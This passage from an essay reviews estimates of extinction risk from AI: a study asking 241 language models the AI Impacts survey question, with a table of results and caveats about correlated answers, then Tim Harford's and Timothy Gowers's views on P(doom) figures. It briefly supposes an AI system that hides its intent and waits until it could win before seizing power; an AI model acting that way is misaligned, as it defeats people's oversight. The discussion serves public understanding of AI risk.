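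Language models may be an extreme case of this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the broad question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, word for word. On November 6, each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Each answer gave a probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, a 90% confidence interval, a main cause chosen from four, and a short explanation.

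| | Language models | AI researchers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers differed far less than the researchers' did, and the newer models' answers were the most alike. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates but slightly raised the top of their ranges.

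Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. The models' training data probably included the survey question, its published results and much other writing about AI risk, and developers then shaped how the models answer sensitive questions. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their figure of 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers to this question, but it would have appeared often in the training data. Ord gave the same figure in 2020, and it was the researchers' median answer to the survey's version of the question about human inability to control AI.

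The number of models adds little weight. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers would contain about as much information as two independent ones, and the correlation could easily be higher among models that learned from much the same text.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have information about their own abilities that bears on the risk, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Expensive models may instead retain more of the text they were trained on. Developers could test this by training a model on text without the published estimates and then asking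 it the same question. Until someone does, the study mainly shows what answers people get when they ask AI systems about the risk.

### Harford and Gowers

In *The problem with P(doom)*, written in October 2026 after Hubinger's estimate had made the news, the economist Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. Harford saw more promise in the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly forecasts by AI models, because they also cover disasters as small as a thousand deaths. People will be able to observe whether those disasters happen, and the results might reveal something about the larger risks. That works only if small and large AI disasters have similar causes, and an AI system that waited to act until it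 could win would not cause smaller disasters first.

Harford also says that people make some forecasts as small talk and others to get attention or build a reputation. He retells a story about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said that he would die three days before the king. Harford suspects that talk of AI doom distracts people from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, though he gives no evidence that these dangers get less attention because of it.

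Harford's best example is a forecast that might have been accurate and still useless. A maker of mainframe computers carefully predicted how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s, but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. Much of that power ended up in laptops and game consoles. A 10% probability of AI catastrophe would have the same defect even if it were perfectly accurate, because a government couldn't use it to decide whether to prepare for a sudden seizure of power or a slow handover of decisions. Harford questions whether exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about preventing either.

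The mathematician Timothy Gowers examines the arguments in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He explains that he had recently joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced a move into AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, and joined because he didn't know how worried he should be.

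Gowers repeats a calculation in favour of the institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This counts only people alive today, so it avoids the enormous numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor object to. But for the figure to be right, the 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Fodor estimates the total risk at only 0.05%, which is less than the proposed reduction. And nobody has shown that mathematicians could achieve a reduction of this size.

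Mostly, though, he doesn't rely on numbers. He thinks of the debate as a series of layers. The first contains the objections people think of immediately, the second the standard answers to them, and the third the replies to those answers. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards most of what he said then as first-layer argument. He asks people who dismiss the danger for first-layer reasons to learn the standard answers and reply to them, but he doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular level of risk.

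This helps show whether someone has engaged with the subject, but it is a poor guide to who is right, because the people who have built up the most layers are usually those who were worried to begin with. Gowers also admits to a bias in the other direction. He had avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared that being convinced would oblige him to act. He wondered how he would face his one-year-old grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of reasons for exaggeration doesn't account for people who avoid the subject for this reason, and nobody knows how many there are.
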